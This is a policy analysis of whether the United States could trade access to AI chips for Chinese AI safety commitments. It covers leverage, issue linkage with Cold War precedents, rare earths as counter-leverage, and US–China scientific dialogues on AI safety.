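Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain how one country can come to control what another depends on. Companies tend to join the networks that others already use, so money, goods and information end up passing through a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can collect the information that flows through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

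The 2015 Iran nuclear deal is a close precedent for trading access to a chokepoint for a security commitment. SWIFT, a Belgian-based messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments, connected some 11,000 institutions by 2016. It disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under European sanctions that Washington had pressed for. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief that included reconnection. Losing SWIFT was only part of the pressure, since Iran had also lost much of its oil income.

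To use a chokepoint as leverage, a government needs laws that let it control the supplier's sales. The United States can use export licensing to stop Nvidia from selling a chip to China. It has less control over chipmaking machines, because key suppliers are Dutch and Japanese. Washington could therefore decide alone to offer China Nvidia chips, but it would need the Dutch government's agreement to offer ASML's scanners.

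Chokepoints also tend to weaken with use. In April 2018 the United States barred ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, from buying American components, and ZTE nearly collapsed. Farrell and Newman write that the ban appears to have made the Chinese government reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers. In their theory, countries stay in a network only while leaving would hurt them more than staying.

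### Conditions for leverage

Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the concept as exploiting a network position to gain "a bargaining advantage". Cutting a country off can hurt it without producing any such advantage. For chips to buy a safety agreement, four things have to be true:

- China values access to the chips more than it dislikes the safety measure.
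- China cannot soon replace them with its own.
- China believes it will get the chips if it complies and lose them if it does not.
- The United States is willing to spend its leverage on safety.

Using chip controls as bargaining leverage requires the United States to be willing to relax them, which is a problem because they exist to keep advanced chips away from China. An official who thinks China should never have these chips would not offer access to them in exchange for cooperation on AI safety.

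### Proposals for using chips

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the chip controls in early 2023. He now thinks they have failed, because Chinese developers are only about six months behind. In a May 2026 interview with The Wire China, he suggested offering to loosen or remove the controls as a "sweetener" for a safety and non-proliferation agreement. He would keep them until China agreed.

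Under Mallaby's agreement, both governments would review models before release and decide how companies could release them, much as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. Chinese developers would have to stop publishing the weights of their most powerful models. Mallaby expects other countries to join because none has a complete AI supply chain of its own.

Mallaby's argument has a tension. If the controls barely slow China down, the United States loses little by lifting them, but China also gains little. Mallaby could reply that the controls have disrupted important Chinese companies, a harm that model rankings don't measure. His colleague Chris McGuire expects the chip shortage to hurt China more as AI needs more compute. If he is right, Washington could demand more in return for lifting the controls later.

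Mallaby thinks China may restrict its own Mythos-level models anyway to protect its networks, so the United States would waste its leverage by bargaining for that. But he adds that China might keep such a model off its own internet and still let foreigners download it. The valuable concession would then be a limit on what Chinese developers release abroad. He is optimistic about getting one, based on about 30 conversations during an eight-day book tour, though his own translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything except acceleration.

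*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed a club of countries led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate their frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI with poorer members, and withhold chips and cloud computing from countries outside the club. The club could expel a member that broke the rules and cut off its supply. Haydn Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement" uses a similar idea. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites it as a non-proliferation treaty for advanced chips.

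O'Keefe leaves open whether China should join the club. He concedes that a successful Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken it unless China were a member. He also warns that a country might take the shared chips and then break its promises.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes using access to markets as well as chips as leverage. An International AI Organization would certify countries whose civilian AI rules met a minimum standard, while national regulators dealt with the companies. Certified countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified ones, and could refuse to sell them chips. A country might also have to enforce these bans to keep its own certificate. Governments normally have to coordinate to punish a rule-breaker, but under this arrangement punishment would be the default unless they coordinated to prevent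 it.

The import ban would put pressure on China even if it made all its own chips, because it would still want to sell goods abroad. But China could retaliate against countries that enforced the ban, and customs officers would struggle to tell which AI model had helped design a product such as a washing machine. The United States might also fail to qualify, because its federal safety arrangements with AI companies have been largely voluntary.

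Some American officials favor selling chips to China to keep it dependent on American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to sell enough for Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". Developers would keep writing software for Nvidia's chips, Huawei would lose customers, and Washington would keep the power to cut off supply. The strategy gives up some leverage now to preserve more for later. But stating the plan publicly gives China a strong reason to avoid becoming dependent. In the following weeks, Chinese authorities questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors and discouraged companies from buying its chips.

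### An illustrative bargain

Suppose the United States offers China chips in return for a limit on dangerous models. The numbers below are invented and measure how much each side gains or loses compared with no deal.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Value of what it receives | 10 (chips) | 7 (safety limit) |
| Cost of what it gives | 6 (safety limit) | 4 (supplying chips) |
| Net gain | 4 | 3 |
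| Net gain if Chinese chips halve the value of access | −1 | 3 |

Both countries gain from the deal at first. Once China's own chips reduce the value of American chips to China from 10 to 5, China would be giving up 6 to get 5, so it refuses. The United States still wants the deal but can no longer get it on these terms.

Washington could save the bargain by adding something worth more than 1 to China that required the United States to give up less than 3, such as a tariff cut or a newer chip. But if the value of access fell below 3, the two countries together would lose more from the bargain than they gained, and an addition would help only if it created new value.

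If McGuire is right about compute, American chips will become more valuable to China, but Chinese chip production reduces their value. Bessent thinks Chinese chips are "probably many years behind", AsiaOne reported, which would let Washington wait. But Chinese processors already made up more than 41% of AI chip shipments in China in 2025, according to Fudan University.

### What the United States got for the H20 and H200

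The Trump administration has twice allowed Nvidia to sell China a chip that it had previously blocked. In July 2025, for example, it agreed to license the H20, which it had restricted in April. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the licences were part of a trade deal on rare-earth magnets. The next month Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

In December 2025, after trade negotiations, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. Neither the H20 deal nor the H200 deal included any conditions on AI safety.

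The Beijing summit in May 2026 was an obvious opportunity to link chip controls to AI safety, because both governments wanted an AI dialogue and Washington had just approved about ten H200 buyers. But US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said chip controls were "not a major topic of discussion". Fudan University notes that Trump first said the subject "didn't come up" and then said it did. Four months later, Stan (2026) observed in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the governments had signed nothing on safety and that Chinese customs was still blocking the licensed chips.

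The United States has shown that it will trade chips for minerals and money, but it has never publicly tried to trade them for safety. Some supporters of safety talks oppose the idea. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, favours exchanging testing methods with China but wants Washington to reject any "chips for safety" deal, as he says it did in 2024. Beijing has been willing to connect chips to other disputes. It brought up export controls at Geneva and, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, pressed for looser ones during the TikTok negotiations.

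### How much China wants the chips

Chinese companies want H200s, although Bessent attributed weak sales to a lack of Chinese orders. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported on 6 November that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. On the mainland, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million weaker Nvidia graphics cards that comply with US export rules.

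The Chinese government has let in only small numbers of H200s. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US commerce official, told Congress that a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received the first licensed deliveries in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run the chips held there, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

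By November several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 Nvidia H200s, a small part of the 75,000 Washington had reportedly approved for each buyer. Chinese officials had reportedly told companies that they could use limited numbers of H200s to train models but should favor Chinese processors for running them. Beijing seems willing to depend on Nvidia for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, while reserving the rest of the market for domestic suppliers.

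Beijing turned down most of the H200s when Washington asked for nothing on safety, so it is unlikely to accept a safety limit in exchange for the same chips on the same terms. It might accept one for a better offer, such as Blackwell chips or H200s without the revenue share and US testing. Beijing may also be holding back approval to get such an offer, since buyers have a reason to look uninterested while bargaining.

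Rented chips may give Washington more leverage. Moonshot rents its computing power and favours foreign providers, Faisal writes in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (2026). The company usually takes six months between major models but expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which draws on the same Reuters reporting. Faisal adds that Z.ai planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but may now have to wait until 2027.

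*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models across the industry could fall up to nine months behind their competitors. These forecasts do not isolate the value of chips, because, as The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* notes, American developers were also making distillation harder that month. The Moonshot estimate also comes from unnamed sources and assumes a total cut-off, whereas the November rule allows smaller rentals and lets larger providers apply for licences.

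Renting chips has two advantages over selling them as a bargaining tool. Chinese customs cannot hold up a chip that stays in Malaysia, and the provider can end a rental if the customer breaks its promises. For example, the Commerce Department could license a data centre to serve Moonshot on condition that outside experts test each new model before Moonshot publishes its weights. The mid-February 2027 licensing deadline for existing data centres would be a natural time to try this. But the scheme would bind only companies that rent abroad, and Beijing could order them to stop renting.

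### Rare earths as counter-leverage

China has its own chokepoint in rare earths. Its companies refine most of these metals and make about 90% of the strongest permanent magnets, which go into car motors, missiles and computer drives.

In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them. Its magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford stopped production at a Chicago factory for a week. The US responded in late May by restricting sales of chip design software to China. It lifted that restriction in early July under a deal to restart Chinese rare-earth shipments.

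In October 2025 China announced worldwide controls that went much further, but it paused them within about three weeks, when Washington suspended its Entity List expansion. The controls would have covered some foreign-made products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value, and Chinese officials would have reviewed supplies for advanced chip production case by case.

These exchanges show that chokepoints can produce quick concessions, but using them this way leaves the United States with less to trade for safety commitments. China gives up little by restarting magnet exports, because its manufacturers want to sell the magnets anyway. It would give up more by accepting a limit on AI models. As long as Washington keeps loosening technology controls in exchange for rare earths, Beijing has no reason to offer safety measures. American negotiators may have no choice but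 to make this trade, because car and weapons factories need magnets immediately, while the benefit of a safety agreement is uncertain and may be years away.

China's leverage will also weaken as China uses it. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. New mines, refineries and magnet factories take years to build, so China will probably keep much of its advantage for now.

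### Whether China could rely on an American promise

In the illustrative bargain, suppose China has to accept the safety limit before the chips arrive. It gives up 6 for certain and gains 10 only if the United States then delivers the chips, so it should agree only if it thinks delivery is at least 60% likely. If the United States delivers first, it gives up 4 for a limit worth 7, so it should agree only if it thinks China is at least 57% likely to comply.

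Recent experience gives Beijing reasons to doubt that Washington would keep its side of a bargain. Washington reversed its H20 policy within three months, and it restricted rented chips ten months after loosening its policy on the H200. The Iran nuclear agreement is an even worse precedent. International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits, but Trump withdrew in May 2018 and restored sanctions, including penalties on foreign companies that did business in Iran.

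Congress adds to the uncertainty because it could block chip licences under the AI Overwatch Act even after China had begun to comply. Lawmakers tried to undo an earlier chip concession in 2018. Trump had lifted the ban on supplying ZTE after an appeal from Xi, and the Senate voted to restore it through that year's defence bill. House and Senate negotiators later dropped the provision, so ZTE kept its supplies.

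The president could ask Congress to approve a bargain in advance. A law could keep export licences available for as long as inspectors certified that China was meeting its safety commitments. A later Congress could repeal it, but that would take more effort than changing a Commerce Department rule. The current mood in Congress makes such a law unlikely. Still, an American negotiator can use that hostility by telling China that lawmakers will reject any deal without serious safety measures. This helps only if China also believes that Congress would accept a deal that included them.

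China's control over rare earths could make American promises to supply chips more believable. If Washington took Chinese concessions and then cut off the chips, Beijing could stop exporting rare-earth magnets. The United States could likewise withhold the next chip delivery if China broke its safety commitments. Each country's chokepoint would help enforce the agreement, although either side could also use its chokepoint in an unrelated dispute.

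Small steps, as in Osgood's method, would also limit what either country could lose. If the two governments divided the illustrative bargain into ten equal parts, China would risk 0.6 at each stage instead of 6, and the United States 0.4 instead of 4. Rented computing suits this approach because a provider can renew it month by month, but open-weight models do not because a developer cannot withdraw them after release.

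## Linking safety talks to trade or keeping them separate

Linkage means making progress on one issue conditional on a concession on another, as in a deal that would exchange chips for safety commitments. The alternative is compartmentalization, in which governments negotiate an issue separately so that disputes elsewhere do not stop the talks. Linkage can produce agreements that neither government would accept in pieces, but each part then depends on the others surviving.

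### Why linking issues can produce an agreement

Governments often use linkage to get more out of an advantage they already have. A country that dominates trade might, for example, threaten tariffs to win a dispute over fishing rights. *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations* (Tollison and Willett, 1979) attributes most of the well-known linkage proposals of its time to this motive, but argues that linkage can also benefit both sides. Two governments that care most about different issues can both gain by swapping concessions, just as two people with different tastes can both gain by swapping goods.

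Suppose Washington wants a limit on dangerous AI models and Beijing wants relief from chip controls. The numbers in this invented example are each country's gains or losses compared with having no agreement.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit alone | +4 | −1 |
| Chip relief alone | −2 | +3 |
| Both together | +2 | +2 |

China would refuse the safety limit alone and the United States would refuse chip relief alone, but both gain from a package that combines them. Whether both gain depends on how much each country dislikes what it gives up. If chip relief lowered the US payoff by 5 instead of 2, the package would leave the United States worse off by 1, and it would refuse.

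Sebenius (1983) pointed out in *Negotiation arithmetic* that adding an issue can also ruin an agreement that was within reach. Suppose both governments are ready to warn each other about AI incidents, which is worth 1 to each. If China also insists on chip relief, which is worth −2 to the United States, the American total falls from 1 to −1. The United States then refuses the deal, and neither country gets the warnings.

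Sebenius also noted that a powerful party can add issues to gain at the other's expense. Washington might threaten to impose a new chip control, a loss of 3 for China, unless China accepted the safety limit, a loss of 1. China would do better to give in, but it would be worse off than before the threat and would have a reason to escape the agreement as soon as it could.

### The cost of a larger package

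Agreements that cover more issues take more work to negotiate. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, observe that the two founding papers on linkage both stressed higher transaction costs, meaning the time, information and effort that negotiating takes. An agreement on both chips and AI models would involve more agencies, companies and legislators than an agreement on either alone, and any of them might block it.

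A package also lasts only if all its parts last. Suppose chip relief has a 50% chance of surviving Congress, and the safety limit has an 80% chance of surviving disputes over compliance. If those risks are independent, the package has a 40% chance of surviving. If it is worth 2 to each country when it survives and nothing when it fails, its expected value to each is 0.8. Incident warnings negotiated separately, worth 1 to each country and with a 90% chance of surviving, have an expected value of 0.9. The warnings are therefore slightly better, unless the package's chance of survival rises above 45%.

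The governments could also pursue the package and the warnings on separate tracks, which together would be worth 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7 to each country. If negotiators put the warnings inside the package, the combined deal would be worth 3 but would survive only 40% of the time, so its expected value would be 1.2. In this example, it makes sense to link only the concessions that could not succeed alone.

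Putting the warnings on a separate track does not fully protect them. China, for example, suspended climate talks over Taiwan. But even if the warnings also ended in half of the cases where the package failed, the two tracks would still be worth about 1.4.

### Linkage in the Cold War

Richard Nixon made linkage a principle of American policy when he became president in January 1969. With Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, he tried to make arms talks depend on Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War and calming the Middle East. Soviet leaders had already said they were ready to discuss missiles, so Nixon thought he could ask for something in return. He got little help but let the talks begin that November anyway.

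Linkage worked better over Germany, where each side had something to trade because Moscow cared most about borders and the Western governments cared most about Berlin. In August 1970 West Germany signed a treaty accepting the European borders the Soviet Union wanted, but it would not ratify the treaty until Moscow agreed to secure Western access to West Berlin. Moscow then held back the last Berlin document until West Germany ratified. Both agreements took effect in June 1972.

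The Soviet Union kept arms control separate from other disputes when that suited it. On 8 May 1972, Nixon ordered the mining of harbours in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, two weeks before he was due in Moscow. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, received him anyway, and on 26 May they signed the first limits on strategic missiles.

In a trade agreement of October 1972, the Soviet Union promised to repay wartime debts and the United States promised to charge Soviet goods its normal tariffs. Congress added a condition in December 1974 by passing the Jackson–Vanik amendment, which denied normal tariffs to communist countries that restricted emigration. Its main target was the Soviet limits on Jewish emigration. The Soviet Union repudiated the trade agreement in January 1975. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975.

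The amendment may not have been the only reason the Soviet Union repudiated the trade pact. Congress had also limited government export credits to $300 million, while Soviet leaders had hoped for up to $40 billion, according to the encyclopedia entry *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*. JTA's *100 Soviet Jews Say Repudiation of Trade Pact with U.S. Not Due* reported that more than 100 Soviet Jews signed a letter blaming the credit limit rather than the emigration condition. The signers had a reason to defend the amendment, which was meant to help them.

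Publicity probably mattered as well. In December 1974 the Soviet government published a letter in which its foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, denied having given any assurances on emigration. Moscow had let more Jews leave when it did not have to admit that it was doing so in return for trade benefits. If Washington publicly describes a safety limit as a condition for access to chips, Beijing could find the limit hard to accept for the same reason.

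Senator Henry Jackson defended the amendment despite the Soviet reaction, arguing in JTA's *Jackson Reaffirms Justification for Linking U.S.-Soviet Trade with Russian Emigration Practices* that relaxing the law would reward a Soviet breach of good faith. Later events gave him some support. Emigration rose sharply in 1978–79 and 1989–91, when Moscow again wanted trade benefits, and reached 213,042 in 1990. By then, however, Mikhail Gorbachev was loosening many other restrictions on Soviet citizens.

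Arms control talks continued throughout the trade dispute. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume XVI, Soviet Union* (2012) covers the Vladivostok summit of November 1974, where President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev settled the outline of a second treaty on strategic weapons, SALT II. Negotiations on the treaty continued after Moscow rejected the trade terms.

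An unrelated crisis later stopped the ratification of SALT II. President Jimmy Carter's administration had defended the treaty as worth having whatever the Soviet Union did elsewhere, and Carter and Brezhnev signed it in June 1979. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote, and the Senate never approved the treaty. Its prospects had been doubtful even before the invasion. Both governments still wanted restraint and could check it by satellite, and they broadly kept to the treaty's main limits until the United States deliberately exceeded them in November 1986.

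Western technology embargoes did even less to stop arms control. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted sales of strategic goods to communist countries through a committee known as CoCom. Every major US–Soviet arms treaty dates from those years. On 18 June 1982, President Ronald Reagan extended a ban on supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline so that it also covered American companies' foreign subsidiaries. Talks on long-range nuclear weapons opened in Geneva 11 days later. Reagan dropped the pipeline ban at the end of 1982 after allies protested. The talks broke down a year later over new American missiles in Europe.

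In 1987 the United States also pursued technology controls and arms control with the Soviet Union at the same time. In June the US Senate voted to ban imports from the Japanese company Toshiba, because a subsidiary had sold the Soviet Union machine tools that could make quieter submarine propellers. In December Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty that eliminated their intermediate-range missiles.

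### Why chips are harder to separate than missiles were

The Cold War embargo, coordinated through CoCom, restricted computers and machine tools, while the arms treaties limited missiles that the Soviet Union built for itself. Because the two covered different goods, American negotiators could agree on a missile ceiling without changing any export licence, and tightening the embargo did not change the ceiling.

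Organisation also helped keep arms control separate from trade. Arms negotiators had their own delegations and spent years on the subject, while other officials dealt with trade. The US and Soviet economies had little to do with each other, so there were few commercial disputes to spill over into arms talks. The United States and China trade on a far larger scale, and Bessent and He Lifeng handle both tariffs and AI.

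An AI safety agreement may limit the same chips that Washington's export controls restrict. Those controls already act as a cap on Chinese compute, which the United States imposed without China's consent. For example, the two governments could agree that no developer may train a model on more than 100,000 advanced chips. If export controls kept the largest Chinese developer at 60,000, the limit would restrain only American companies. It would restrain both countries' companies if Washington relaxed the controls. The negotiators would therefore have to discuss export licences to judge what each side was giving up.

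The two countries would also disagree about whether to keep the controls once China had accepted a cap. China would ask why it was still subject to them, while the United States would want to keep them in case China cheated.

Governments faced a similar problem with nuclear technology, since a country can use the same enrichment plant to make reactor fuel or bomb material. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. This is a precedent for linking trade to safety when the restricted technology is also the source of the danger. But most of those countries had never started to build the weapons they gave up, whereas China already trains models near the frontier.

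A limit on compute is only one possible agreement. The two countries could also agree to warn each other about AI incidents, keep nuclear weapons under human control, and test whether AI models can help people create dangerous pathogens. These measures do not depend on how many chips China can buy, so the Cold War experience with separate tracks still applies to them.

### The 2026 dispute over the agenda

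Several American analysts who wrote about the 2026 talks wanted to keep chip controls out of them, but they had different plans for the controls themselves. MacCarthy and Schonander proposed that neither government offer anything in return for a safety measure, and that any talks on export controls take place separately. They also proposed that Washington not use the safety talks to hold back Chinese AI, for example by pressing China to give up open-weight models, which the US government encourages at home.

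Under this version, China would leave its main complaint out of the talks, and the United States would leave out one of its main worries, open-weight release. But open-weight release is also the easiest way for a dangerous model to reach criminals. MacCarthy and Schonander would let the two sides work on making open models more secure. They accept that red lines and release limits might come up eventually, after smaller exchanges have built some trust.

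McGuire wants an equally narrow agenda, but he would tighten export controls at the same time to make China more willing to accept limits. The controls would influence the result without being on the agenda, so his plan is closer to the coercive linkage Sebenius described than to separation. McGuire also calls this combination the best way to achieve long-term AI safety. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably reply that if chip controls are part of American safety policy, they belong in safety talks.

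Kimmel advised leaving the controls to economic channels, but that would no longer keep them separate from safety talks, because the AI dialogue now runs through an economic channel too. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two countries had held their AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The ministry expected to stay in touch about follow-up work through the same mechanism.

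A column in Jewish World Review made a moral case for keeping safety talks separate from trade, arguing that "existential risks can't become bargaining chips". Sebastian Mallaby, who proposed relaxing chip export controls in exchange for a safety pact, sees no reason to exempt them from negotiation. He called them "an act of aggression", according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*.

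Chinese officials have not accepted the separation either. They protested against the controls during the Geneva talks in 2024, and Roytburg reported that looser controls were among Xi's main requests for the September 2026 summit. Three days after the summit ended, Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry said the AI dialogue was integral to a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Guo did not mention chips, but his wording would let Beijing argue that a new chip rule violates the principles behind the dialogue.

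Beijing has some support abroad for this view. At the UN Security Council in September, Pakistan warned governments not to turn safety measures into "instruments of denial of technology", according to Roytburg. Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries.

China has been more flexible in practice than in its statements. The May summit revived the AI talks with little discussion of chip controls. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributed the limited discussion partly to China's progress towards self-sufficiency. China also agreed to the incident channel in September without any announced relief from the controls, and Xi promised more cooperation on AI in November despite the new rule on rented chips. None of these steps required China to give up much,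 so they do not show that it would accept a binding limit while the controls remained.

### How far China would accept separation

Each government can set its own negotiating position, but both must agree to keep a subject off the agenda. If Chinese officials regard export controls as the main threat to China's AI security, an American refusal to discuss them looks like a decision to put American security ahead of China's. The Chinese word *anquan* makes this easier to argue because it covers both a model that escapes control and a supplier that cuts off chips.

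China also has a practical reason to bring up export controls wherever it can. In China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, said that Beijing needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and should "negotiate night and day" with friendly members of Trump's team before the G20 summit in Miami. The article reports that Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose department had also helped to draft the latest chip curbs, sat with Trump in Shenzhen.

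Safety work can also create new trade restrictions. MacCarthy (2026) proposes in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that American cloud companies and model-sharing sites should host foreign open-weight models only after the models pass a US safety certification. He offers this as an alternative to a ban, and American models would face the same tests. But Chinese developers would then need to pass the tests to reach many American customers, so a technical disagreement about the tests would also be a trade dispute.

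Trade restrictions can complicate even a simple exchange of safety information. If Chinese experts reported that one of their models could help an attacker break into a power grid, Washington might use the report to justify banning the model. The two governments could promise not to base trade restrictions on anything they learned in the talks. Neither could easily verify that the other had kept the promise, because officials cannot forget what they have heard and might claim to have found the same flaw themselves.

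Complete separation within each government would be undesirable. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that agencies have to coordinate economic and security interests and be able to authorise follow-up work. Without that, a leader's support "produces a channel rather than a process". An official who knew about both the safety talks and the next chip rule could at least warn the president if both were due in the same week.

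A looser form of separation looks achievable. Chinese delegates could state their objections to the controls at the start of a session and pass them to trade officials, leaving the technical experts to carry on. This would work as long as the objections did not become a condition for continuing. They did not in Geneva, where the two sides argued about chips and still agreed to keep talking, and the Lima statement on nuclear weapons followed six months later. The arrangement would suit incident warnings and shared testing methods, which depend more on regular meetings than on concessions. It would not be enough for a limit on compute, because Beijing's complaint about the controls would then concern the subject of the negotiation itself.

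## Scientific contacts, safety institutes and access to models

Technical experts can keep cooperating during trade disputes only if they know one another, may legally work together and can examine the same models. Restrictions affect all three conditions, sometimes by law and sometimes because people avoid anything the law might forbid.

### Unofficial dialogues

The Brookings Institution and a security research centre at Tsinghua University run the longest-lasting Track II dialogue on AI, which began in October 2019. It has held twelve rounds with delegations of nearly 40 experts, according to Yaqi Li's essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* on China Focus, a University of California San Diego blog. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation fund it, so neither government can end it by cutting a budget. Its main product is a glossary, last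 updated in January 2026, that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), the organisers attribute the dialogue's survival to mutual interest rather than trust, since both governments worry that AI could cause an escalation neither wants.

The Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit, has brought scientists together for five International Dialogues on AI Safety since October 2023, in Ditchley Park, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five red lines, including AI systems that copy themselves autonomously and AI that helps develop weapons. The Shanghai meeting in July 2025 dealt with deception by AI systems. The statements from these meetings are not binding, but some signatories advise their governments.

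Concordia AI does much of the organising on the Chinese side and has written research with the Carnegie Endowment. Its safety forum in Shanghai in July 2026 featured the Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, the American sociologist Alondra Nelson and Xue Lan of Tsinghua, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China* (2026). A few meetings, known as Track 1.5 dialogues, include officials. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports that Chinese agencies and American participants, including the Asia Society, held their third such dialogue in Beijing in August, with AI on the agenda.

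### Whether research cooperation grew

Li argues that joint research on AI governance intensified under the second Trump administration while official cooperation broke down. The essay cites the International Dialogues, a March 2026 workshop at Fudan University and the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 list of safety research priorities with 88 signatories from 11 countries. These are good evidence that contact continued but weak evidence that it grew, because the essay does not compare the number of meetings or joint papers before and after January 2025. Three of the five dialogues took place before Trump returned to office, so the series has, if anything, slowed.

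Across AI research as a whole, the number of joint US–China papers quintupled after 2010 and reached 9,660 in 2021, according to Stanford University's AI institute, HAI. No other pair of countries produced as many. But both countries were publishing far more papers overall, so their research ties could have been weakening even as the number of joint papers rose.

In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) tried to correct for differences in how much countries collaborate overall. In 2021, for example, Italy wrote 198 joint papers with France and Tunisia wrote 52, but France accounted for 15% of Tunisia's collaborations and only 5% of Italy's. They compared the real links between countries with those in random networks where each country kept roughly its real number of collaborations and partners. On this measure, the United States and China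 have worked together less than expected, and the shortfall grew between 2000 and 2021, so the chip controls of October 2022 cannot have started the trend.

Other studies put the turning point later. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that US–China collaboration on AI research peaked in 2019, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) covers more than 100,000 papers from leading conferences up to mid-2024. In machine learning, the share of co-author pairs working in different countries fell to about 5% in 2020–24, and the study suggests that worsening US–China relations were partly responsible.

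Computer vision does not fit that explanation well. Although Washington has blacklisted several Chinese computer-vision companies, about 40% of the field's papers had authors from more than one country in 2020–24, a higher share than before. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) found that the share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors fell between 2018 and 2022 in all 20 fields it examined, by 17.3 percentage points in psychology but only 2.7 in engineering. Technology controls should have caused a larger fall in engineering. The study points instead to the growth of Chinese science, because a country that produces more papers on its own will have a smaller share of joint ones even if the number of joint papers stays the same.

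None of these studies looks at AI safety separately. Monthly output of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to Concordia figures in Jewish World Review, but that count covers Chinese research in general, not joint work with Americans. Most likely, a small group of safety researchers kept talking while ties across the much larger AI field weakened.

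Most evidence on visas and travel comes from personal accounts. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that he sees "very few, if any" collaborations and that colleagues hesitate even to give a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at an American public university said it had become very hard to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. American scientists blamed visa restrictions and the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022 and mainly targeted scholars of Chinese heritage.

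Washington has also sent mixed signals. In August 2025 Trump said he planned to admit 600,000 Chinese students, more than double the number then in the country. The next day, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Warns of Rising Export Control Risks for Academia, Researchers* (2025), American counterintelligence agencies published guidance warning universities that adversaries were exploiting their openness. Xiao writes that researchers need to be able to join safety discussions without fearing that doing so will make future travel harder. She recommends meeting online or in third countries.

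These worries matter for American research too. According to the Carnegie Endowment, studies of top AI papers have found that researchers originally from China contribute at least as much to American output as researchers from the United States.

### When a research partner joins the Entity List

In early 2025 the US government put two Chinese organisations with a record in international AI safety on the Entity List. The first was Zhipu, a developer now known abroad as Z.ai. In May 2024 it had been the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises organised by Britain and South Korea. The listing took effect on 16 January 2025 and also covered nine related companies. The US government said they advanced China's military modernisation through AI research (Federal Register, 2025).

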